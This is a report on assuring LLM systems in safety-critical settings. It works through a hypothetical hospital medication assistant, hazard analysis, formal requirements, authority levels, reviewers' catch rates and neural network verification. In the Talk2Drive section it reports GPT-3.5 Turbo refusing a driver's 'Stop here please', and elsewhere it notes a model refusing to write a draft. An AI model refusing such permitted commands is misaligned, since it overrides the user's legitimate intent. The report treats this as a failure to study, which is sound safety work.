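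The analysis grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. It proposes using LLMs for the repetitive part, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist, but people who know the ward still have to judge the results.

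STPA also gives no probabilities and can't explain why a model misreads a particular note. It is most useful for finding protections outside the model, such as putting the patient's weight next to the dose.

### Three requirements to test and one that resists testing

The hospital can now turn some of the unsafe actions into requirements:

1. The system shows no draft for a drug if the patient's allergy list contains that drug or its class.
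2. Every dose on the screen lies within the limits on the hospital's drug list for the patient's age, weight and kidney function. If one of these values is missing, the system shows no dose.
3. Within ten minutes of a surgeon recording a hip replacement, the system shows either a draft for an anticoagulant or a notice that it has drafted none, with the reason.

A tester can decide from the records whether the system met each of these, but they don't cover everything. The first depends on a correct allergy list. The second would stop most tenfold overdoses, but not where the permitted range is very wide, as it is for morphine in patients who have taken it for a long time.

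"Every draft must be appropriate for the patient" is closer to what the hospital wants, but it is hard to test. Two good pharmacists may disagree about an anticoagulant for a frail patient who often falls, because they weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding differently. The hospital can test some parts of "appropriate" separately, such as the absence of duplicate drugs and known interactions. For the rest, it can count a draft as appropriate if two of three senior pharmacists accept it. The resulting score measures agreement with three people who may all miss the same problems, and human or automated judges also make errors.

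### Defining failure and its severity

Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure and defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) × p(x).

The sum is over all possible inputs x, where p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use and wrong(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise. For an LLM that answers the same note differently on different runs, wrong(x) becomes the probability of an incorrect answer. Calculating the sum requires an operational profile for p(x) and an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output was a failure, for wrong(x). The total leaves out any kind of error that the oracle overlooks.

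Omissions are easy to overlook. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a benchmark of medical consultations that counts missing actions as well as wrong ones, and compares the advice with doing nothing. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises its results for 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up sources. The recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

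*IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful advice and harmful omissions separately for six models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average score for advice, 0.09, but the second highest for omissions, 1.13. An LLM assigned these scores, so the exact values may be imprecise. Even so, a hospital that considered only harmful advice could have picked GPT-5.2 as the safest of the six.

The hospital also has to decide how bad each failure is. In aviation, the severity of a failure determines how often it may happen. In Pai's example, missing a No Entry sign counts as minor because the pilot is also watching for signs. The alert may therefore fail up to once in 1,000 flight hours, and a fault analysis determines how much of that failure rate the trained component may account for. Medicine has no equivalent table matching severity to allowed failure rates for LLMs, and Khlaaf considers it difficult to set a tolerable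 risk for systems whose failures are so hard to predict.

*Patient Satisfaction with Clinical Pharmacist Communication and Its Association with Treatment-Related Problems*, a study in Jordanian public hospitals, used a common scale for medication errors that runs from A to I. A is a situation that could lead to an error, B to D cover errors without harm, E to H cover temporary or permanent harm, and I is death. The grade depends on what happened to the patient, so a tenfold overdose that the pharmacist catches counts as an error without harm.

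To test the model, the hospital has to grade what would probably have happened if the pharmacist had approved the draft. It therefore needs one definition of failure for the draft and another for the whole system, which fails only if the patient receives the wrong treatment or misses a necessary one. If the model refuses to write a draft, the model has failed, but the system can still work if the pharmacist notices that the draft is missing.

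### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Some requirements are precise enough for a formal language, in which a program can check them. Linear temporal logic describes what must hold over a sequence of events. Suppose the hospital wants the system to check a patient's allergies before it shows any draft. For each patient, the rule is

G( request → ( ¬show W check ) ).

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, or for ever if that never happens". Whenever a request for a draft arrives, the system must show no draft until it has completed an allergy check. The sequence request, check, show obeys this rule, but request, show, check breaks it. If a second request arrives after the check, the system must check again before showing a draft. A system that never completes its check also obeys the rule as long as it shows no draft, so the hospital needs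 another rule requiring that drafts eventually appear.

The formula can't establish that the check is adequate, because "check" is only the name of an event. A check against an empty allergy list would satisfy the rule.

Someone also has to decide what the ordinary words in a requirement mean. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that must "promptly" notify the other attendees when it moves a meeting. In their formal version, an email to every attendee must directly follow each change. A program can check this rule, but "promptly" could equally have meant within an hour.

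### Can language models translate the rules?

Few pharmacists can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using LLMs to translate requirements from plain language. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck. They warn that a checker working from a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan. As evidence, they cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations preserved the original meaning.

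The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Each model received a description of a puzzle and had to write the puzzle's starting position and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning software can read. In the puzzles, a robot hand stacks blocks, a robot carries balls between rooms, or robots paint floor tiles. The researchers used templates to generate 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a correct translation. Their program turned each model's translation into a graph and checked whether it described the same problem as the correct translation, even if the two were written differently.

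Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its translations were problems that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% were the right problem. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 2 27B got the problem right 34.2% of the time, the best result among the five models tested. These figures are for two particular models from 2024. Many of the errors were technical. The models declared object types that the puzzle's definition didn't use, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

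Newer models have almost solved these puzzles. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to three attempts at each and feedback between attempts. GPT-4.1 mini kept the meaning in 27% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 93% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in 100%.

The results were less clear for problems that involve time and numerical quantities, as drug orders do. At least 93% of the two stronger models' translations passed the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. A translation can differ from the reference and still be right, so nobody knows how many of the translations that didn't match kept the original meaning. One of the automatic checks was an LLM's judgment, which agreed with a human's in only 13 of 24 cases that Rosa and colleagues examined by hand.

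The old figures are thus poor evidence about current models, but specification may still be the bottleneck because real requirements, unlike the puzzles, can omit facts that the translation needs. A hospital policy to "avoid ibuprofen in patients with poor kidney function" does not define "poor" or specify whether one dose is acceptable, and no translator can preserve a meaning that nobody settled. An LLM could still help by drafting the formula along with a few sequences of events that the formula allows and forbids, which a pharmacist could judge without reading the logic.

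### "Aligned with human values" as a requirement

ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles, covers value alignment in only a few short sections. Feakins and colleagues report that it defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent" of the system. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, written statements of values and training on human preferences.

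There is a reasonable case for including a general demand for alignment. A model that can produce any text can do harm in ways that no hazard analysis will list, and developers who must meet a general demand have to look beyond their list. Many developers of general-purpose AI regard alignment as essential to safety. Feakins and colleagues also show that alignment can have a definite place in an engineering argument. They treat misalignment as one possible cause of delayed steering, and require the team to state what alignment means in the vehicle.

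Khlaaf argues that alignment is about whether a system does what people want, whereas safety is about the harm it may do even when it does. For example, an automated car is meant to move into the correct lane before a turn, but doing so can cause a crash. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². An engineer can test this requirement without settling any question about values.

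The two halves of the ISO definition can also conflict, and the definition doesn't say which takes priority. The refused stop command in the Talk2Drive tests is a likely example, with training in good behaviour overriding the driver's intent. Dantas and colleagues see the same weakness in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of written principles. They say that two principles may conflict and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them.

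The objections to using the phrase as a pass-or-fail requirement are convincing, but requirements can still come from values. Doshi and colleagues begin their version of STPA by listing the people a system affects and what each of them values. They turn each value into a loss, look for behaviour that could cause that loss and write a requirement against that behaviour. For instance, a patient values having a say in treatment. The loss is receiving a drug the patient has refused, and the requirement is that the assistant shows no draft for any drug the record lists as refused. A value that nobody on the team thinks of produces no requirement, which is the best reason to keep the general demand in the documents and keep testing for harms outside the list.

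## Deciding how much authority the model gets

A wrong draft can cause harm only if someone or something acts on it. How often that happens depends partly on how much the hospital lets the assistant do by itself. The same LLM could highlight test results for a pharmacist, draft orders for approval or send orders straight to the ward, and the hospital would need very different evidence for each.

### From background support to direct control

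Proposed uses of LLMs in cars range in authority from voice control of the entertainment system to steering. Between these extremes, Feakins and colleagues list helping with hazard analysis before release and explaining why an automated car is turning.

Aviation has a more exact scale. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and ranks AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

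| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Not involved | Counts last year's orders by drug |
| 1A | Helps the user take in information | Full | Highlights kidney results in the notes |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Drafts an order for approval |
| 2A | Acts by itself while the user can check and stop every step | Full | Sends each order while a pharmacist watches |
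| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with the user | Partial | Divides the day's orders with the pharmacist as work builds up |
| 3A | Acts by itself and alerts the user to problems | Limited | Sends orders and calls a pharmacist for exceptions |
| 3B | Acts with no user present | None | Sends orders with no pharmacist on duty |

The agency's examples help show where one level ends and the next begins. A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at level 1B. An automatic landing is at 2A, because the pilot can still decide to go around. A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot to agree on how to divide the work is at 2B. At 3A, one operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight only after an alert.

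Developers have to classify a system by the most it can do, and choose the higher level when in doubt. If the hospital let the assistant send routine orders by itself at night, with a pharmacist on call for alerts, the assistant would count as level 3A during the day as well. Utah's plan would move Doctronic from something like level 1B, where a practitioner authorises every renewal, towards 3A.

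The medication assistant is at level 1B on EASA's scale. The levels describe who is entitled to decide, which may differ from who actually decides. A pharmacist who approves every draft without reading it has full authority on this scale, but in practice the model is making the decisions.

### When a tool may need no qualification

Engineers qualify a tool by collecting evidence that they can rely on its output. In its September paper, EASA gives a rule of thumb for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

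The rule is attractive for LLMs because the deployer, who knows little about the model, has to show that the check is reliable rather than the model. It also sets a high standard for the check. For the medication assistant, checking "fully" would mean that the pharmacist examines every part of every draft and looks for missing drugs. Checking "independently" would mean that the pharmacist works out the right order from the patient's record, not from the assistant's summary of it.

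Checking the drafts takes time. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) timed two junior pharmacists in China, who needed an average of 2.33 minutes to review an outpatient prescription without help. The typical prescription had two drugs. At that speed, 2,000 drafts would take 78 hours a day, or about ten pharmacists working full shifts, and inpatient cases are usually more complicated. A hospital that buys the assistant to save pharmacists' time therefore has a strong incentive to check less than the rule requires.

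### Response time and the Talk2Drive experiment

In a moving car there may be no time for a check. Talk2Drive would be at least level 2A in a real car, because the software carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Feakins and colleagues divided their 30 spoken commands equally between a highway, an intersection and a car park. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres per second, which gives these distances:

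| Model | Mean delay | Distance | Longest delay | Distance | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 51 m | 4.62 s | 128 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 86 m | 4.55 s | 126 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 101 m | 5.24 s | 145 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (LLM only) | 486 m | 105 s | 2.9 km | 19 of 30 |

Transcription alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the car would have travelled 33 to 45 metres before responding even if the LLM had answered instantly. Feakins and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but stopped because it was too slow. They conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their conclusion is convincing for the set-up they tested, but the delay also depends on the hardware and on how much text the model generates.

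The last column compares each model's choice with simple keyword rules, which are not always right. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rules and all four models selected a lane change to the left. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed more clearly when it refused "Stop here please", since the other three models chose to stop.

Some of the apparent successes are also troubling, because the models were probably guessing from the description of the scenario in their prompts. OpenAI's transcription software, Whisper, reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to the word "you", and Gemini still chose to stop. In another run, Whisper turned a request to leave easily after an event into a sentence in Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still chose the exit. A driver couldn't tell such a guess from a command the system had understood.

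Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that 30 commands are too few to show how often such failures happen. The longest delay also matters more for safety than the average, and the longest of 30 delays is a poor guide to the longest in a year of driving.

These timings don't apply to newer models. A small model on the car's own computer would avoid network delay but could still be slow. The 14-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues installed in their hospital took 15 to 30 seconds per prescription on consumer-grade hardware, though it could write up to 5,120 tokens each time and a steering command needs only a few. A carmaker has to time the exact model on the exact hardware, set a deadline, and decide what the car does if no answer arrives in time.

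A supervising driver adds further delay. If the driver needs three seconds to notice a wrong lane change and react, the car travels another 83 metres. The medication assistant has far more time, because the hospital allows ten minutes for an anticoagulant draft. Even a delay of 105 seconds would fit within that limit, and the pharmacist has time to think.

### A risk budget for the medication assistant

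How good the model has to be depends on how many of its errors the pharmacist catches. The hospital can write this as a budget:

h × (1 − c) ≤ r.

Here h is the proportion of drafts that would harm the patient if the pharmacist approved them, c is the proportion of those drafts that the pharmacist catches, and r is the proportion of harmful orders that the hospital allows to reach patients.

Suppose the hospital sets r at one in 100,000. If the pharmacist catches 90% of the harmful drafts, one in ten gets through, so at most one in 10,000 of the model's drafts can be harmful. If the pharmacist catches only 60%, the same model error rate means that one draft in 25,000 becomes a harmful order that reaches a patient. With 730,000 drafts a year, that is about 29 harmful orders instead of seven. To stay within the limit, the model would have to produce no more than one harmful draft in 40,000,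 and demonstrating even one in 10,000 takes a great deal of testing.

An average catch rate can also hide which type of error does the most harm. Suppose half of the harmful drafts contain a wrong dose and half omit a necessary drug, and the pharmacist catches 95% of the wrong doses but only 25% of the omissions. The average is 60%, but omissions make up 15 of every 16 errors that get through. Halving the model's omissions would therefore nearly halve the harm, but halving its dosing errors would barely reduce it.

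### How often professionals catch the model's errors

The 90% in the budget is an assumption, and experiments give some idea of how realistic it is. In the simulation closest to the medication assistant's design (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked the drafts before sending them (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it adequately, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Three-quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

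Pharmacists did better at a simpler task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of pills with reference images, 100 times with advice from an image-recognition network and 100 times without. Without advice, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong pills. When the network wrongly approved the pills, they rejected 76.7% if it gave only its verdict and 83.3% if it also displayed how certain it was. Each pharmacist saw only two of these wrong approvals, so the last two percentages represent 23 and 25 decisions out of 30, too few to show that displaying certainty helped.

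Teaching users about AI's weaknesses doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult GPT-4o's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnosis, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

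Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 came with a wrong suggestion. On those 12, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a real AI product, but the pharmacists who check the assistant's drafts would also see a long run of correct ones before each error.

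Time pressure is also a concern in a busy pharmacy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI help to make 560 judgments about whether a measurement exceeded 25%. They changed their minds to match the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

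The most favourable figure for human checking comes from dictated medical notes. *For the record* (2026), a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions are particularly hard to spot. Clinicians who check their own dictation can remember what they said, an advantage that a pharmacist checking someone else's notes doesn't have.

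If the pharmacists' catch rate matched one of these figures, the budget would allow the following rates of harmful drafts:

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | The model may err harmfully at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumed in the budget | 10,000 drafts |
| 88% | Transcribed notes in *For the record* | 12,000 |
| 77% | Pill photographs, verdict only, in Lester and colleagues | 23,000 |
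| 25% to 35% | Drafted patient messages, as reported by epocrates | 65,000 to 75,000 |

None of these tasks is the same as checking medication orders, so the hospital can't just pick a row. But the range shows that the required quality of the model can vary by a factor of seven, depending on a number that few hospitals have measured.

### Where people and models did better together

These experiments were designed to measure the damage from bad advice. Others have measured the overall effect of AI help, and it is often positive.

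Liu and colleagues report the most striking gain. Two pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of which senior colleagues had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked with the model and the other without it. Without the model, they found 34 of the 62 (55%). With its alerts, they found 61, and the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. They also dismissed ten of the model's 15 false alarms.

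This model checked orders that doctors had written, whereas the medication assistant writes them. The model also flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the experiment couldn't test what the pharmacists would do when it missed one. Without the model, pharmacists with one or two years of experience missed 45% of inappropriate prescriptions, which makes a 90% catch rate for the assistant's errors look optimistic. However, senior pharmacists may do better, and many inappropriate prescriptions are less dangerous than a tenfold overdose.

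Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested six pharmacists on 91 errors in 40 complex invented cases. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with an LLM, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the LLM alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Pharmacists with the LLM identified 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm. But for wrong dosage regimens, their accuracy fell from 52% alone to 43% with the LLM. Dosing is central to the medication assistant's task, so a better overall score would be poor evidence for this use.

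*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer overall benefit, along with some harm. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw an LLM's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the LLM's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

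When the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Displaying sources next to each draft order could therefore weaken the pharmacist's check when a source appears to support a wrong dose.

Human review also doesn't always improve on the model's own performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which physicians with AI help did not automatically outperform the AI alone. In one of them, GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though it did well by itself. Reviewers can reject good advice as well as bad. These results don't justify removing the pharmacist, because average scores on test cases don't show whether a human or the model is better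 at catching rare, dangerous errors.

### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

A human reviewer is not always a sufficient safeguard. EASA writes that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Reviewers can still catch errors, and in many of these experiments they stopped most of the AI's. A pharmacist, for example, knows things that are missing from the notes, can phone the ward, and has the authority to reject a draft.

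One difficulty is that people and models can make the same mistakes for the same reasons. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. The physicians' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of cases with the suggestions and 62.3% without.

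When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and those who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the suggestions misled anyone. Trust in the AI can't explain the 38.8%, because those physicians never saw its suggestion. They had heard the same misleading conversation. Similarly, if a note omits an allergy, both the assistant and the pharmacist who reads that note may miss it. Multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would make the system look much safer than it is.

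The experiments also contain far more errors than the hospital expects. The AI was wrong in about a fifth of the cases in the pill and message experiments, and in half of the cases for the misled physicians in Pakistan. If ten pharmacists share 2,000 drafts a day and the model errs harmfully once in 10,000, each pharmacist will meet a harmful draft about once in 50 working days. The experiments don't show whether people stay alert when errors are that rare. This is hard to study directly because a trial that waited for 100 such errors would need a million drafts, or 500 days of the assistant's work.

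The hospital could instead mix drafts with known errors into the pharmacists' normal work, using invented patients so that an approved error harms nobody. If the pharmacists caught 90 of 100, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true catch rate lay between about 83% and 94%. At the lower end, the hospital could allow the model one harmful draft in about 17,000. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, including omissions. Too many planted errors would make the pharmacists more careful than usual and inflate the measured catch rate.

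If the catch rate proves too low, the hospital can try to raise it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which half of the advice from ChatGPT-5.1 was again deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Asking pharmacists to write down their own dose before they see the draft might help too, though the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did the equivalent and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the LLM disagreed. An automatic guard could stop some of the errors that people miss.

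The hospital could also give the model less authority. If doctors write the orders and the LLM only checks them, an error the LLM misses leaves the patient no worse off than before, as long as the pharmacists still check as carefully as they used to. But they may become less careful. *When Silence Signals Safety* (2026), an editorial on AI in prescription checking, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. Liu and colleagues see the same danger in their own system and recommend regular audits of the prescriptions it didn't flag.

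## What can be proved about a model or its outputs

The risk budget for the medication assistant allows at most one harmful draft in 10,000, and far fewer if pharmacists miss more errors than hoped. Tests can only sample the notes the assistant will receive. A mathematical proof would cover every note in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers can produce such proofs for small networks, but for LLMs they can so far prove only narrow statements. Some researchers therefore try to prove that individual outputs are correct.

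### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input never break a required property of the output. Write f for the network, x₀ for the original input, ε for the largest permitted change and ψ for the required property. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

For an image, the distance ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel. The runway detector's team might require that the marked edge move by no more than two pixels when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%. A proof would cover every combination of such changes, but it wouldn't show that the detector marked the edge correctly in the original image. It also wouldn't cover an image of the runway under snow, which differs from the original by much more than 1%.

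A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof that a property holds for every input in a permitted range or a counterexample, an input in that range that breaks the property. It is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time.

### How verifiers bound a network's output

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which computes a range for every number inside the network, layer by layer, up to the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results to get z. Simple interval arithmetic puts y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and therefore z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z equals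 2x₁ and actually lies between −2 and 2.

Both ranges are sound, because neither leaves out a possible value. But the wider range isn't tight enough to prove a requirement that z stays below 3.5. CROWN avoids this problem by bounding each quantity with linear formulas in the original inputs, so that x₂ still cancels. Another remedy is branch and bound, which cuts the input range into pieces and bounds each one separately. If we cut both inputs' ranges in half, the highest maximum that interval arithmetic gives for any of the four pieces is 3, which proves the requirement.

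Verifying a network is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. Many networks consist of weighted sums and switches called ReLUs, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Verifiers often split the problem into cases by whether each switch is on or off, and 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these early, but the problem is NP-complete for these networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

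### The success with ACAS Xu

The best-known success concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large tables of advice into 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible turns. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, was the first of its type designed for deep networks. Christensen and colleagues report that it proved ten properties of early versions of these networks. One property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property covers a wide range of encounters, so it is more useful than robustness around a single case.

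A network can satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice. Christensen and colleagues' approach, which combines a network with a table of corrections, matches the original table at every grid point, but there is no proof for the points in between. An earlier version used verifiers to cover 304,000 whole regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

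Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed under two minutes for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write it in two months.

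Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a case very close to the limit can produce different results on different hardware.

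### Why transformers are harder

LLMs are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the model scores the tokens it can look at, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of numbers called values. With two tokens whose scores differ by d, the weight of the second is

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Suppose small changes to the input can move d anywhere between −1 and 1. Then w lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the tokens' values are 0 and 10, the output is 10w, which lies between 2.7 and 7.3. The values also depend on the input, and if each can shift by 1, the output can range from 1.7 to 8.3.

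The next layer starts from this wide range. If its score difference is the first output minus 5, that difference lies between −3.3 and 3.3, and the new weight lies between 0.04 and 0.96. After only two layers, the verifier's bounds give almost no information about which token matters, and an LLM has dozens of layers.

Some of the widening comes from the method of calculation, and better methods can avoid it. If both tokens had the value 10, the output would have to be 10, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint and gets a range from 5.4 to 14.6. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint into its bounds. It also tracks the multiplication inside each score, where both factors depend on the input.

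Depth also makes ordinary networks harder to bound. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals in parts of a network to save memory, the output bounds moved by at most 5.6 with four layers but by up to 792 with six. Memory is also a limit. One network's main layer of weights took 4 GB, and bounding its output for 2,048 inputs at once took 27 GB.

### Distance is not meaning

An LLM first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Verifiers usually use these embeddings to measure the distance between inputs, because text has no natural scale. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share no words. However, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, even when their meanings differ. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" appear in similar sentences but need opposite treatments.

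One response would be to train the model so that its output changes only slowly with the embedding for every input. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that such a limit prevents the sharp distinctions that make attention useful. The medication assistant needs these distinctions because, for example, the word "no" before "known allergies" should change the draft greatly.

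The distances in existing proofs are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues mostly allow changes of 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, which is reasonable for their purpose of studying the model's internal mechanisms. For a hospital, though, the region contains only one real note, the original, and every other point is a list of numbers that no text would produce.

It would be more natural to define the permitted changes as word substitutions. If each word in a 50-word note has five acceptable choices, there are 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, variants. At a billion notes a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs may have to test every variant, because the model could fail on any it skips. A practical proof therefore has to use the model's internals and cover many variants at once.

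In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) draw a region around the embeddings of each word's synonyms. Together, the regions contain every combination of synonyms, so a proof can cover them all without listing them. The regions also contain many points that match no word, and a failure at one of these points can block the proof even if the model handles every real combination correctly.

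Some properties cannot be proved because they are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym from a standard database, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. These changes are not always errors, since some of the synonyms may have altered the meaning and several next words may be equally good.

Developers can train models to make stronger certificates possible. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) penalises a model during training for being sensitive to word substitutions and for letting that sensitivity change quickly. This raised certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a model gets right with a guarantee that no permitted substitution changes the answer.

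Such training can reduce accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The one with the most certified answers was right on 84% of ordinary test images and certified on 66% for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was right on 57% and certified on 35%.

### The largest language models verified by 2026

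The 2026 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the transformers it included for image classification had at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The benchmark's designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. Another benchmark had networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of them containing transformers, but only five inputs could vary.

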